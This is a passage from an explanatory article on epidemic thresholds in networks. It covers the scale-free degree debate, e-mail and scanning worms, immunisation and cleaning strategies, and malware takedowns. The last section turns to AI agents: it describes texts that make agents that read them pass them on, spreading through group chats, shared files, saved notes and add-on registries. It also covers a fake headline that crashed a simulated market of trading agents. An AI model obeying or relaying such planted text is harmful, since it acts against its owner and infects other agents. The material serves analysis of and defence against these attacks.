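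In *Mathematics and the Internet* (2009), Willinger, Alderson and Doyle went further and argued that the router maps were too unreliable to support a power law. Researchers had drawn them with traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses a packet passes through. A router has a different address for each of its connections, and it is hard to tell which addresses belong to the same router. Traceroute also misses some switching equipment, so all the routers around that equipment seem to be directly linked to one another, which can create false hubs on the map. Routing tables avoid these errors but omit many of the links between operators.

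If an infection did spread from router to router, a hub at the edge would still help it, though less than one in the core. The largest hub on Goltsev and colleagues' router map would by itself keep the eigenvalue estimate of the threshold no higher than 0.031, wherever the hub was. However, that estimate depends on the map's accuracy and would be meaningless if the hub were not real.

### Are scale-free networks rare?

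A straight line on a logarithmic plot is weak evidence for a power law, because other distributions can look almost as straight. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) instead applied statistical tests to 928 networks from biology, technology, social life and other fields. For each list of degrees, they found the power law that best fitted the largest degrees and tested whether the data could plausibly have come from it. They also compared the power law with four alternatives, including the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve.

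Only 4% of the networks met the strictest criteria, and 49% showed no evidence of scale-free structure. A log-normal distribution fitted better than a power law in 48% of networks and worse in 12%. Maps of network operators from CAIDA, an internet research centre, did much better than most networks. About half of them met the second-strictest criteria, which require a γ between 2 and 3 and no better-fitting alternative, and a power law was at least plausible for the rest. None of the social networks met either set of criteria. This matters more for viruses than the result for operator maps, because e-mail contacts form a social network.

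Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-free Networks Well Done*, objected that no real process produces a perfect power law. They allowed the form

P(k) = ℓ(k)k^−γ,

where ℓ(k) is any function that hardly changes, in relative terms, when a very large k is doubled. This leaves the shape at small degrees completely open. It also makes a significance test impossible, because a distribution of this kind can look like anything in a finite sample. Voitalov and colleagues therefore estimated γ with three different methods and called a list of degrees a power law if all three gave a value below 5.

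By this standard, 49% of their 35 undirected networks qualified. The limit of 5 is generous, and they call it arbitrary. Their other figure is more useful for epidemics. In 29% of the networks, including the CAIDA map of operators, all three estimates were below 3, the range in which the 2001 threshold goes to zero.

van der Hoorn, Voitalov and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with classification, hypothesis testing, and estimator convergence*, pointed out that even the Barabási–Albert network fails the strict definition. If each new node forms one link, the exact distribution is

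P(k) = 4/[k(k + 1)(k + 2)].

The pure power law 4/k³ is 32% too high at k = 10 and 3% too high at k = 100. This discrepancy matters little for Broido and Clauset's method, which excludes the smallest degrees. A more serious problem comes from a simulation in the same paper, in which Van der Hoorn and colleagues applied the test to networks grown by preferential attachment with γ = 2.1. The test usually wrongly rejected the power law when the network had fewer than about 10,000 nodes. Roughly 70% of the networks in Broido and Clauset's collection were smaller than that, so some of the rejections were probably caused by small size.

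*True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) compares each network with smaller samples of its own nodes. Many of the networks changed with sample size as scale-free networks should. In *Rare and everywhere*, Holme (2019) attributes much of the dispute to two meanings of "scale-free". Some researchers use the term for the data they have, and others for what a network would become if it kept growing in the same way forever.

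The two sides agree fairly well about the network of operators, at least. But operators are organisations, and one does not catch a virus from another by exchanging traffic with it.

### Does the exact shape matter?

The difference between a power law and a log-normal distribution has little effect on the threshold of a real network. Suppose the degrees in a large network are log-normal, with an average of 6 and a median of 2. If k is treated as continuous, ⟨k²⟩ is 324, so the 2001 formula gives

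λc = 6/324 ≈ 0.019.

A Barabási–Albert network with the same average degree has a threshold of 0.048 at a million nodes and 0.032 at a billion. The log-normal network has a lower threshold at any realistic size, even though it is not scale-free. A log-normal network of a million nodes already includes nearly all the hubs that contribute to its ⟨k²⟩.

The log-normal network also accounts for White's coincidence reasonably well. Its mean-field equations give a prevalence between one in ten thousand and one in a hundred when λ is between about 0.019 and 0.026. The upper end of this range of λ is 40% above the lower end, compared with about 1% on a homogeneous network and 85% on the Barabási–Albert network. Viruses can therefore be rare without having almost identical spreading rates, and this requires hubs but not a power law.

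Persistence through reinfection does not require a power law either, since Bhamidi and colleagues' theorem also covers random networks with log-normal degrees.

Some results depend on the tail. For a power law, the 2001 threshold is exactly zero only if γ is 3 or less and, as Holme stresses, only on an infinite network. The formulas for how prevalence changes with λ and how quickly the threshold falls with network size require a specific γ, so they are unreliable for a network whose tail only resembles a power law.

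Broido and Clauset accept that scale-free models can help locate an epidemic threshold when real degrees are merely heavy-tailed. They are more sceptical of results that depend on how ⟨k²⟩ behaves as networks grow ever larger. Across 3,662 lists of degrees, they found no general tendency for ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩² to grow as fast as the theory assumes. Networks with a few hundred nodes often had a higher ratio than networks many times larger. Comparing unrelated networks cannot show how any one of them would change as it grew. It does show that size alone is a poor guide to the threshold, so one has to measure the degrees in the network the infection spreads through.

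### E-mail contacts

Newman and colleagues collected the address books of a large university computer system. Of the 16,881 people who had read their e-mail in the previous 90 days, 4,581 had an address book, with an average of 12.45 entries for other people in the network. The listed person also listed the owner in only 23% of cases. If each entry is counted as a link from the owner to the person listed, the 16,881 people had an average of 3.38 outgoing and 3.38 incoming links.

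Neither the number of address books listing a user nor the number of entries in an address book followed a power law. The share of users listed in more than a given number of address books fell exponentially, by a factor of ten for about every 20 additional books. The distribution of entries per address book had a longer tail, a "stretched exponential" that depends on the square root of the number of entries, but it also falls faster than any power law.

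When links are one-way, hubs lose much of their advantage in spreading a virus if the machines that receive from many others do not also send to many. In this network, people with large address books also tended to appear in many other people's books (correlation 0.53). The averages that Newman and colleagues report imply that the person at the end of a random link has about 16 outgoing links, nearly five times the overall average of 3.38. In a mean-field calculation, this gives a threshold of about 0.06, compared with 0.30 if everyone had the average number of links. The network is not scale-free, but its threshold is still much lower than that of a homogeneous network.

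They also considered a worst case in which the virus infects everyone in every address book it finds. From a suitable starting point, it would reach about 9,100 people, or 54% of the network. Most of the others had no links.

The other well-known study, *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002), reached the opposite conclusion about the power law. It used 112 days of server records from Kiel University and linked any two addresses that had exchanged a message. The network had 59,912 addresses and an average degree of 2.88. Its degrees followed a power law with γ = 1.81 ± 0.10 over a hundredfold range, then fell off exponentially. An exponent below 2 is outside the range that Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani considered, and without the cutoff even the average degree would grow without limit. Calculated from the paper's figures, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is about 58, so the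 2001 formula gives a threshold of 0.017, a twentieth of the homogeneous value of 0.35.

The Kiel records were complete only for the 5,165 student accounts. For other addresses, they included only messages to or from those students, so most addresses probably had more contacts than the map shows. For the student accounts alone, Ebel and colleagues found an exponent of 1.32 ± 0.18, again with a cutoff. The exact value of γ is therefore uncertain, but there is little doubt that degree varies widely.

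The two studies also measured different things. Newman and colleagues considered message traffic only indirectly relevant to viruses, since most messages do not carry one. But some viruses take addresses from stored messages instead of the address book, and traffic is a better guide to how those spread. In *Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues name Klez as an example. They mapped four months of e-mail in a large corporate department and found a moderately long tail but no power law.

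*Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks*, a 2007 survey, nevertheless describes all the e-mail networks it covers as scale-free, including one of 1,667 users at a university in Tarragona, Spain. Voitalov and colleagues applied their three estimators to e-mail data from the same university and found that the degrees did not qualify as a power law even under the generous definition.

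Zou, Towsley and Gong, in *Modeling and Simulation Study of the Propagation and Defense*, argued that address books understate the reach of hubs because they leave out mailing lists. A computer may hold only a few dozen addresses, but if one is for a popular list, a worm can reach thousands of people through it. Zou and colleagues examined more than 800,000 Yahoo! groups, which ranged from 4 members to over 100,000, and took the heavy-tailed distribution of sizes as evidence that e-mail contacts are heavy-tailed too. They used a power law in their simulations because no other suitable network generator was available, but acknowledged that real e-mail contacts may not follow one strictly.

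Mailing lists probably make e-mail worms harder to contain, but they can do so without giving some people far more contacts than others. If all 1,000 members of a list can write to each other, each has 999 contacts, and the epidemic threshold within the list is about 0.001 even though every member has the same degree. A moderator who blocks the worm's message removes all these links at once.

### Worms that try random addresses

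A scanning worm generates possible internet addresses rather than taking them from an address book, contacts each one, and infects any vulnerable machine that answers. Balthrop and colleagues represent this as a network in which two machines are linked if they can communicate. Within a company, for example, almost every machine is linked to every other, so all nodes have nearly the same degree, as in White's simplest case.

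Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers, infected about 359,000 machines in less than 14 hours in July 2001, according to Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2002) in *Code-Red*. Slammer attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, and Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90% of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

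Both worms grew exponentially at first, as the homogeneous model predicts. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had taken the apparent absence of exponential growth among real viruses as support for scale-free contacts. Code Red became a counterexample months after their letter appeared.

The arithmetic is simple. Let V be the number of vulnerable machines, I the number infected, s the number of addresses that an infected machine tries per second, and δ the recovery rate. There are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible addresses of the older kind that these worms scanned, so

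dI/dt = −δI + sI(V − I)/2³².

This is the equation for a homogeneous network with different symbols. The worm can spread if sV/2³² is greater than δ, and this condition doesn't depend on how many contacts any machine has.

With 75,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 57,000 was vulnerable. To double every 8.5 seconds, Slammer had to spread from each infected machine to a new one about every 12 seconds, which required roughly 4,700 attempts per second. It could send them this fast because it fitted into one small packet and did not wait for a reply. Slammer was above its threshold as long as machines stayed infected for more than 12 seconds on average. For Code Red, the same calculation gives about 53 minutes.

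Infected machines with fast connections could send many more copies of Slammer than the others, but they were no more likely to receive one, because the worm chose its targets at random. In the 2001 theory, hubs lower the threshold so much because they are both more exposed and more infectious. If only the sending rate varies, the threshold depends on the average rate.

Slammer also did not need hubs to reinfect machines. It existed only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it but left the machine as vulnerable as before. At the peak, infected machines together tried about 55 million addresses per second. If they had covered all addresses evenly, they would have tried each one about every 80 seconds.

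Firewalls and private networks hide many machines from the rest of the internet, so not every machine can send packets to every other. IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, also has too many addresses for a worm to search at random. If 75,000 vulnerable machines were scattered randomly over its 2¹²⁸ addresses, a machine making 4,700 attempts per second would need about 3 × 10²² years to find one. A worm would have to find targets another way, such as through address lists or links between sites, and the number of contacts each machine has would matter again.

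A worm can also use several networks at once. Nimda, which appeared in 2001, searched for web servers by trying about 400 addresses per second, and it also copied itself between the disks of machines that shared an administrator. Balthrop and colleagues mapped a network of the second kind, made up of 382 machines at a large corporation. The degrees clustered around four values, probably because the company had a few standard types of machine or administrator. They noted that Nimda would have spread over something more like the web if it had followed hyperlinks to find its targets. Changing how a worm looks for victims can thus change the network on which it spreads.

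## Can an infection be wiped out on a network with hubs?

In the models, defenders can wipe out an infection on a network with hubs by protecting or cleaning the hubs first. The same effort spread evenly over all machines achieves far less. In real removals, the difficulty has been getting to every copy. Police, companies and even a rival worm have cleaned large numbers of machines, but copies survived on machines and disks that they could not reach, or with the people who wrote the malware.

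### Random immunisation

Suppose defenders immunise a randomly chosen fraction g of the nodes, for example by patching them. An infected node can then infect only a fraction 1 − g of its neighbours, which has the same effect as lowering the spreading rate from λ to λ(1 − g). The infection dies out once this is below the threshold λc, so the fraction needed is

g = 1 − λc/λ.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani tested the formula by simulation at λ = 0.25 in *Immunization of complex networks* (2002). On a small-world network with an average degree of 6, the formula predicted that 36% of nodes would have to be immune, and the simulation gave 38.5%. On a Barabási–Albert network of a million nodes with the same average degree, λc is 0.048 and the formula gives 81%. It gives 87% for a billion nodes, and about 98% for a million nodes with γ = 2.5. The fraction that must be immune approaches 100% as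 λc falls towards zero.

Random immunisation fails because it leaves some hubs able to infect many other nodes. When 80% of nodes are immune, one hub in five is still vulnerable, and a vulnerable hub with 3,000 links has about 600 vulnerable neighbours.

Immunizing nodes makes the infection much rarer. In the mean-field equations for an infinite Barabási–Albert network with m = 3 and λ = 0.25, 37% of nodes are infected if none are immune. If 80% are immune, only 0.25% of the remaining nodes are infected. In the simulations, the infection persisted on large enough networks even when half the nodes were immune.

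These results come from equations that ignore reinfection between fixed neighbours, but *Targeted Immunisation Thresholds for the Contact Process on Power-Law Trees* (Fernley and Jacob, 2023) gives a proof for fixed links. It covers infinite random trees, which resemble the surroundings of a node in a large random network. An infection can spread on these trees however small λ is, even if a small random share of the nodes is immune.

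In their 2002 review chapter, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani argued that anti-virus software works like random immunisation, because users decide for themselves whether to install and update it. They took the long survival of viruses despite widespread protection as evidence. The comparison is probably too simple. A mail server with a professional administrator is more likely to be up to date than a neglected home PC, and if the best-connected machines are also the best protected, ordinary updating does better than random immunisation. Neglected machines could also explain why viruses survive so long.

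### Immunising the hubs

Now suppose that defenders immunise every node with more than K links. In the Barabási–Albert network, the fraction of such nodes is g = m²/K², so K = m/√g. This affects ⟨k²⟩ far more than it affects the number of nodes. The remaining degrees run from m to K, and their contribution to ⟨k²⟩ is

2m² ln(K/m) = m² ln(1/g).

If g is small, the average degree is still about 2m. The threshold is then 2/[m ln(1/g)], and setting this equal to λ gives the fraction needed:

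g ≈ exp(−2/mλ).

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also worked out an intermediate scheme, which they call proportional immunisation. It immunises no nodes with fewer than 1/λ links, and a fraction 1 − 1/(λk) of the nodes with k links when k is larger than 1/λ. At λ = 0.25, it would immunise 60% of nodes with ten links and 99.9% of those with 3,000. Overall, it immunises a fraction (mλ)²/3 of all nodes.

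The table gives the three fractions for m = 3. The random column is for a million nodes, and the other two come from the formulas for very large networks.

| λ | Random | Proportional | Best-connected first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81% | 19% | 7% |
| 0.15 | 68% | 7% | 1.2% |
| 0.10 | 52% | 3% | 0.13% |
| 0.06 | 20% | 1.1% | 0.0015% |

In the simulation at λ = 0.25, the infection disappeared when about the best-connected 16% of nodes were immune, more than twice the 7% predicted in the table. Assuming that g is small explains little of the difference, since solving the full equation raises the prediction only to about 8%. Immunising 16% means protecting every node with more than about seven links, which is much more than the "tiny fraction" the paper describes, but still a fifth of what random immunisation requires. On the small-world network, choosing the best-connected nodes made no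 difference, because no node there has many more links than the others.

For weak infections the formula is too optimistic for another reason. At λ = 0.06, defenders following it would immunise only 15 nodes in a million and leave hubs with up to about 780 links. On a network with fixed links, the neighbours of such a hub can keep reinfecting it. By the eigenvalue estimate, the largest remaining hub must have fewer than 1/λ² links, here about 280, so defenders would have to immunise roughly 120 nodes, which is still very few. Fernley and Jacob prove that there is a limit of this kind. If the largest degree left after immunisation is above a certain level, the infection has about the same chance of surviving as if nobody had been immunised, and immunisation becomes effective only below a level of the same order. Immunising only the few largest hubs may therefore achieve almost nothing.

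Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani repeated the test on a map of 6,313 internet domains, with an average degree of 3.92 and γ of about 2.2. Immunising a random quarter of the nodes cut the prevalence by less than half, while immunising a very small fraction, chosen for having the most connections, stopped the infection from persisting. The method therefore works on a real list of links, with whatever correlations it contains. The result is little evidence about how viruses spread, because they do not pass from one network operator to another. The physicists' example of an infection that does follow the physical internet is a corrupted entry in the address tables that name servers copy from one another.

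### Finding hubs without a map

We can immunise the hubs first only if we know which nodes they are. Nobody has a map of who holds whose e-mail address, and people may misreport how many contacts they have.

Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a method that avoids this problem. Defenders pick a node at random, then immunise one of its neighbours, also chosen at random. In the four-machine office, picking a machine at random finds the server one time in four. But the server is the only neighbour of each of the three PCs, so this method immunises it three times in four. On a large network without correlations, the probability that the method selects a node is proportional to the node's number of links, which is the same bias that exposes hubs to infection.

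Cohen and colleagues calculated how many nodes must be immune before the remaining ones split into small, separate groups. This is a demanding standard, since immunising that many nodes stops even an infection that always crosses every link. For γ between 2 and 3, random immunisation has to cover practically the whole network, while their method, acquaintance immunisation, needs about 25% of the nodes. Simulations with a million nodes matched the calculation. The advantage remained when hubs tended to link to other hubs, when nodes linked mainly to others nearby, and even when degrees varied fairly little.

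The method requires more questions than immunisations, because many nodes name the same hub. According to Cohen and colleagues, the number of questions needed is 81% of the number of nodes at γ = 2.5 and 52% at γ = 3. Asking each node for several names reduces the share of nodes that must be approached to about 40% and 30%, respectively. Immunising only nodes that at least two others have named lowers the number of immunisations further. Cohen and colleagues also used the SIR model to study infections that do not cross every link, and found a similar or larger saving.

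Other methods use a little more information. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) puts the requirement for acquaintance immunisation at 20–25% and proposes a variant that also uses only local information. In tests on three real social networks and a scale-free model, the variant worked almost as well as targeting the hubs directly. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that following a random chain of links and immunising the nodes along it works as well as asking for acquaintances, because the chain also visits nodes in proportion to their degree. If some links carry more contact than others, immunising the neighbours with the strongest links works better. With a full map of the network, defenders can immunise the nodes that lie on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes, which is among the most effective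 strategies known.

One-way links make acquaintance immunisation less reliable. Following entries in address books leads to people who appear in many books, and these people are the most likely to receive an e-mail virus. But people with large address books of their own would pass it on most widely. In the university network that Newman and colleagues mapped, the two groups overlapped only partly.

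### Cleaning hubs faster

A cure that gives no lasting protection can also restore a threshold. Dezső and Barabási (2002), in *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, let the recovery rate of a node with k links be δ₀k^α instead of the same for every node. The exponent α measures how strongly the cures favour hubs, or how good the defenders are at finding them. With λ now defined as the infection rate along a link divided by δ₀, a weak infection reaches a node with probability proportional to k/k^α, and the mean-field threshold becomes

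λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k^(2−α)⟩.

For α = 0 this is the old formula. For an infinite Barabási–Albert network it works out as

λc = αm^(α−1),

which is positive for any α above zero. With m = 3, the threshold is 0.11 at α = 0.25, 0.29 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 1. Simulations on networks of 10,000 nodes matched the formula well. They could not show whether a very slight preference for hubs is enough, because a network of that size has a threshold anyway.

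Dezső and Barabási argue that favouring hubs also takes fewer cures, with the number handed out falling steeply as α rises. But a higher α also cleans every node with more than one link faster, so part of the improvement comes from extra capacity. At α = 1 and m = 3, the average recovery rate is six times δ₀. If defenders spread the same capacity evenly over a million nodes, the threshold would rise from 0.048 to 0.29. Concentrating it on hubs raises the threshold to 1, about three and a half times as high. The difference grows with the size of the network.

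Cleaning the hubs fast enough is the harder requirement. If the defenders take a week to clean a machine with three links, they have to clean a hub with 3,000 links within about ten minutes.

Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2010), in *How to distribute antidote to control epidemics*, analysed this kind of policy rigorously, without the mean-field approximation. Recovery in proportion to degree works on any network because an infected node with k links transmits at a total rate of at most νk, where ν is the infection rate along one link. If the node recovers at a rate of ck, with c larger than ν, it is more likely to recover than to infect another node first. The number of infected nodes therefore shrinks on average from any starting point, and the infection is gone after a time that grows only as ln N. A hub recovers too fast to infect many of its neighbours, so they cannot keep it infected.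 Chatterjee and colleagues studied isolation by healthy neighbours, which restores a threshold for a similar reason.

The required capacity is c⟨k⟩ per node, so the total grows in proportion to the number of nodes. For a million machines with an average of six links, and a virus that takes two weeks to cross a link, defenders would need capacity to clean more than three million machines a week. Most of it would sit idle, because the policy assigns capacity by a machine's degree, whether or not the machine is infected.

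Contact tracing, which assigns cures according to how many infected neighbours a node has, can be less efficient. *Awareness and Movement vs. the Spread of Epidemics* (2011) summarises a result by Borgs and colleagues that contact tracing on a single hub and its neighbours requires a total capacity that grows faster than the number of nodes. They also showed that on expanders, networks in which every large group of nodes has many links to the rest, no policy can reduce the required capacity by more than a constant factor.

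On other networks, defenders can save much effort if they can see which machines are infected and clean them in a good order. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2015), in *When is a network epidemic hard to eliminate?*, measure the difficulty by counting the links between infected and healthy machines, since new infections can occur only there. Suppose every machine is infected and defenders clean them one at a time, with no reinfection. The network's cutwidth, W, is the largest number of such links present at any one time if defenders choose the order that keeps this maximum lowest. W is 2 in the four-machine office. It is 1 in a chain of any length, because defenders can start at one end and work towards the other.

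Let r be the total rate at which defenders can clean machines, with time measured so that the infection rate along a link is 1. Earlier work by the same researchers showed that if r is at least 4W, and at least 16 times the largest degree times log₂N, the infection disappears within an average time of 26N/r. For a chain of a million machines, an r of about 640 is enough, which is tiny compared with the number of machines. The 2015 paper proves that if the cutwidth W grows in proportion to N and r is below a certain fraction of W, then from some starting points the average time to extinction grows exponentially with N, however defenders choose which machine to clean next. The proof assumes a fixed limit on degrees, so it does not apply directly to scale-free networks, but large hubs would probably not make the task easier.

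This result also explains the advice to remove Conficker by switching off a company's network and cleaning one machine at a time. With no active links, the team can clean the machines in any order and will finish even if it works slowly.

### Limiting what a hub can pass on

Defenders can also slow the infection around hubs without changing the nodes themselves. *Degree-penalized contact processes* (Bartha, Komjáthy and Valesin, 2023) divides the infection rate λ along each link by d^μ, where d is the larger of the degrees of the two nodes it connects. A hub with 3,000 links then transmits at a total rate of 3,000λ if μ is 0, about 55λ if μ is 1/2, and only λ if μ is 1.

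The value 1/2 is critical for a single hub. The hub infects about λk^(1−μ) of its k neighbours before it recovers, and each of them reinfects it with a probability of about λk^(−μ). On average it therefore receives λ²k^(1−2μ) transmissions back, a number that increases with k only if μ is below 1/2. Bartha and colleagues prove the following for random networks with power-law degrees:

| Penalty μ | Fate of a weak infection |
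|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Survives for a time exponential in N, at any λ |
| Between 1/2 and 1, with μ < 3 − γ | Survives for a time exponential in N, at any λ |
| Between 1/2 and 1, with γ > 3 | Dies out in a time of order ln N, if λ is small enough |
| 1 or more | Dies out within a power of N, if λ < 1 |

The second row shows that an infection can survive on a network with very large hubs even when no hub can sustain it with its own neighbours. This happens at γ = 2.2 with a penalty of μ = 0.6, where the infection survives by moving from one part of the network to another. The last row holds on any network.

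A limit on how many messages a machine may send per hour is a practical measure of this type, but it slows only transmission from the hub. The hub's neighbours can still infect it at the full rate, so it receives about λ²k^(1−μ) transmissions back. This number grows with k until μ reaches 1, which means that the limit on the hub's total sending rate must be the same however many contacts it has.

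### Why a restored threshold is not extinction

All these measures aim to bring λ below the threshold. Below it, the number of infected machines shrinks exponentially, but the last infections can take a long time to disappear. Suppose a million machines are infected and each infects 0.9 others on average. The expected number of infected machines falls by a factor of e every ten recovery times, so it takes about 138 recovery times to reach one. If machines take a week to recover, that is more than two and a half years. If each infects only 0.5 others, it takes about 28 weeks.

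This calculation assumes that every infected machine eventually recovers. If the owners of 1,000 machines never clean them, those machines go on infecting others. At 0.9 infections per case, the infection is below its threshold and would otherwise die out, but each of the 1,000 machines keeps about nine others infected at any moment, so the total settles at around 10,000. Conficker's survivors may have been machines that were never cleaned.

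A stored copy of the virus has a smaller effect while protection lasts. If each infected machine infects 0.9 others on average, plugging in an old USB stick starts an outbreak that reaches about ten machines on average and then ends. But protection wears off as people buy new machines, reinstall old software or stop updating. *Recoverable prevalence in growing scale-free networks and the effective immunization* models e-mail viruses on a network that new users keep joining. Infections can flare up again in this model, although immunising hubs remains effective.

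Conversely, an infection above the threshold can die out if something interrupts transmission for a while. Korngut and Assaf (2025), in *Effect of temporary lockdowns on disease extinction risk in assortative networks*, simulated the SIS model on small networks, mostly of 1,000 nodes, briefly reducing the infection rate and then restoring it. In one set of runs, each early case infected 1.47 others on average, and all transmission stopped for two recovery times. The chance that this ended the infection fell with network size N roughly as exp(−0.0122N) when all nodes had the same degree, and as exp(−0.0066N) when half had 85 links and half had 15. For 1,000 nodes, these formulas give about five in a million for the first network and one in 700 for the second. For 10,000 nodes, both chances are practically zero.

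When Korngut and Assaf compared networks on which the infection was equally far above its threshold, extinction was more likely on those with more unequal degrees. Once the few hubs recover, the rest of the network spreads the infection poorly. Their result does not contradict the earlier finding that hubs help a weak infection survive, because that finding comes from comparing networks at the same λ.

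A longer interruption works on large networks as well. If 100,000 machines are infected and all transmission stops, the expected number still infected after 16 recovery times is about 0.01. The time required grows only with the logarithm of the number of infected machines. But no machine is immune after the shutdown, so a single surviving copy, on a disk or an uncleaned machine, can restart the epidemic.

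### Deliberate removals

In August 2003 the Blaster worm began to spread through a flaw in Windows. A week later another worm, Welchia, entered machines through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, tried to install Microsoft's patch, and was programmed to remove itself in 2004. In the models' terms, it both cured and immunised machines. It searched for targets by scanning, so it did not need a list of hubs. The scanning overloaded many networks, including the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet. Blaster was still active a year later, despite Welchia, the patch and a removal tool from Microsoft.

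Emotet, a program that criminals spread by e-mail and used to install other malware, infected more than 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, according to the US Department of Justice. In January 2021, police from several countries took over its control servers and used them to send infected machines an update that uninstalled Emotet on 25 April. Somebody still had the code and another way into people's computers, and in November 2021 a new version appeared, at first on machines already infected with another malicious program, TrickBot.

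PlugX lets an attacker control a computer remotely, and one version copies itself to USB sticks. In 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over a server address that this version contacted, and between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses then connected to it every day. In January 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had used PlugX's built-in self-delete command to remove it from about 4,258 computers in the United States, as part of an operation led by French authorities. The operation reduced the infection but could not end it, because the American warrants did not cover computers in other countries and the command neither prevented reinfection nor cleaned USB sticks. An infected stick could therefore bring PlugX back to a cleaned computer.

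Retadup and Mozi were not completely removed either, and hubs in the contact network were not the main obstacle in any of these cases. Whoever controls the server that infected machines contact can send them all the same command at once, without knowing who is linked to whom. A worm that scans for its targets does not need this information either. The surviving copies were offline, beyond the reach of a warrant or held by the malware's authors, and some cleaned machines were still vulnerable. Immunising hubs would have made it harder for a surviving copy of Emotet to spread by e-mail, but it would not have removed the copy.

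## How are AI agents connected, and what spreads between them?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads messages and files, decides what to do, and acts through software tools. Two agents are linked when one reads what the other writes, and some texts cause agents that read them to pass them on. In experiments, such texts have reached most of the agents in small groups. Much less is known about the networks they would spread through outside the laboratory. Nearly all the published measurements come from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. These measurements show large hubs but do not establish a power law.

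### Kinds of link

Messages are the most obvious link between agents. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running a personal agent, connects to more than 50 messaging services, according to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Agents in a group chat read each other's messages, and each agent's language model receives them in the same stream of text as its owner's instructions. Agents also download add-ons from public registries, so one registry can affect every agent that installs from it.

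Files connect agents that never message each other. For example, one person's agent drafts a report, the person sends it to a colleague, and the colleague's agent reads it. An agent also saves notes and rereads them later, sometimes on a schedule, so a text can take effect long after it arrived. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) got a text to spread over three steps between agents built on different software, so software differences do not necessarily divide the network.

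Agents that use the same model or news feed can also fail together without passing anything to each other. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a stock market with 400 trading agents modelled on the decisions of real language models. One fake headline crashed the market every time, because all the agents read it and sold at about the same time. No epidemic threshold applies to this kind of failure, because the headline reaches every agent in one step. Contagion begins when agents react to one another. In runs without a fake headline, agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%.

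| Link | How one agent affects another | Who can cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat or forum | Other agents read its messages | The operator of the service |
| Shared file | Another person's agent reads it | Everyone who holds a copy |
| Saved notes | The same agent rereads them later | The agent's owner |
| Registry of add-ons | Other agents install what it publishes or recommends | The operator of the registry |
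| Common model or news feed | Usually it does not; the source affects them all | The provider |

### The network on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in January 2026 and works like Reddit, with agents posting in topic groups, commenting and voting. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) collected more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments, written by about 185,000 agents up to 6 October 2026. The number of comments per post had a heavy tail with an exponent of 2.22, although a log-normal distribution fitted it better than a pure power law. Citing Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, they concluded that Moltbook has no epidemic threshold for information, so falsehoods could persist there indefinitely and reach every agent through the hubs.

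This conclusion goes well beyond the data. The number of comments on a post doesn't measure how many agents its author can influence, and a finite network has a threshold above zero whatever the tail of its degree distribution. Even without a threshold, a weak infection persists in only a small fraction of the nodes. A very low threshold on Moltbook is still plausible, because a log-normal degree distribution can lower the threshold as much as a power law does.

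Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, measured links between agents directly. On 2 February 2026 they found 17,417 agents and 161,320 one-way links, each running from an agent to one it had replied to. The top tenth of agents received nearly half of the incoming replies. Attention was therefore more concentrated than in a Barabási–Albert network, where the top tenth of nodes has about a third of all link ends. Mutual replies were less common than chance would produce in a network with the same degrees.

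A reply shows that the replier has read the other agent's text, so an infection can travel from the author to the replier. Agents that receive many replies can infect many others, while agents that write many replies are the most exposed. As with address books, hubs lower the threshold most if the same agents both receive and write many replies. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) found in *MoltGraph* that the most active agents and those that drew the most discussion were largely different. The most active account wrote 2,633 posts and comments in a month, while the agent that drew the most discussion received 3,191 comments on three posts. The overlap seems to be limited at the very top, though these records don't show which agents read without replying.

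Mukherjee and colleagues also built a network of 11,874 agents, linking two agents if they took part in the same burst, defined as at least five agents reacting to one post or comment within ten minutes. The average degree was 50, and the top 1% of agents had 12% of all link ends, compared with 10% in a Barabási–Albert network. The fitted exponent γ was 1.95, and two other versions of the network gave 2.77 and 2.83. All three fits were poor, and Mukherjee and colleagues advise against calling the network a pure power law.

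Their figures imply that ⟨k²⟩ is at least 5,700, so the 2001 formula would put the threshold at 0.009 or lower, compared with 0.020 if all agents had the average degree. But a link in this network means only that two agents reacted to the same thing, and linking every agent in a burst to all the others inflates the degrees. The calculation shows how much hubs of this size could lower a threshold, but it does not measure Moltbook's.

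Moltbook's hubs may also be short-lived. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) covers the forum's first two weeks and reports no persistent "supernodes" in the daily networks. If the hubs change from day to day, the 2001 calculation is a better guide than the later results for fixed links. Posts also lose their audience quickly. De Marzo and colleagues found that a ten-hour-old post attracts comments at roughly a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. However, the distances between agents are short. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) gives an average of 3.44 steps between two agents and a maximum of nine.

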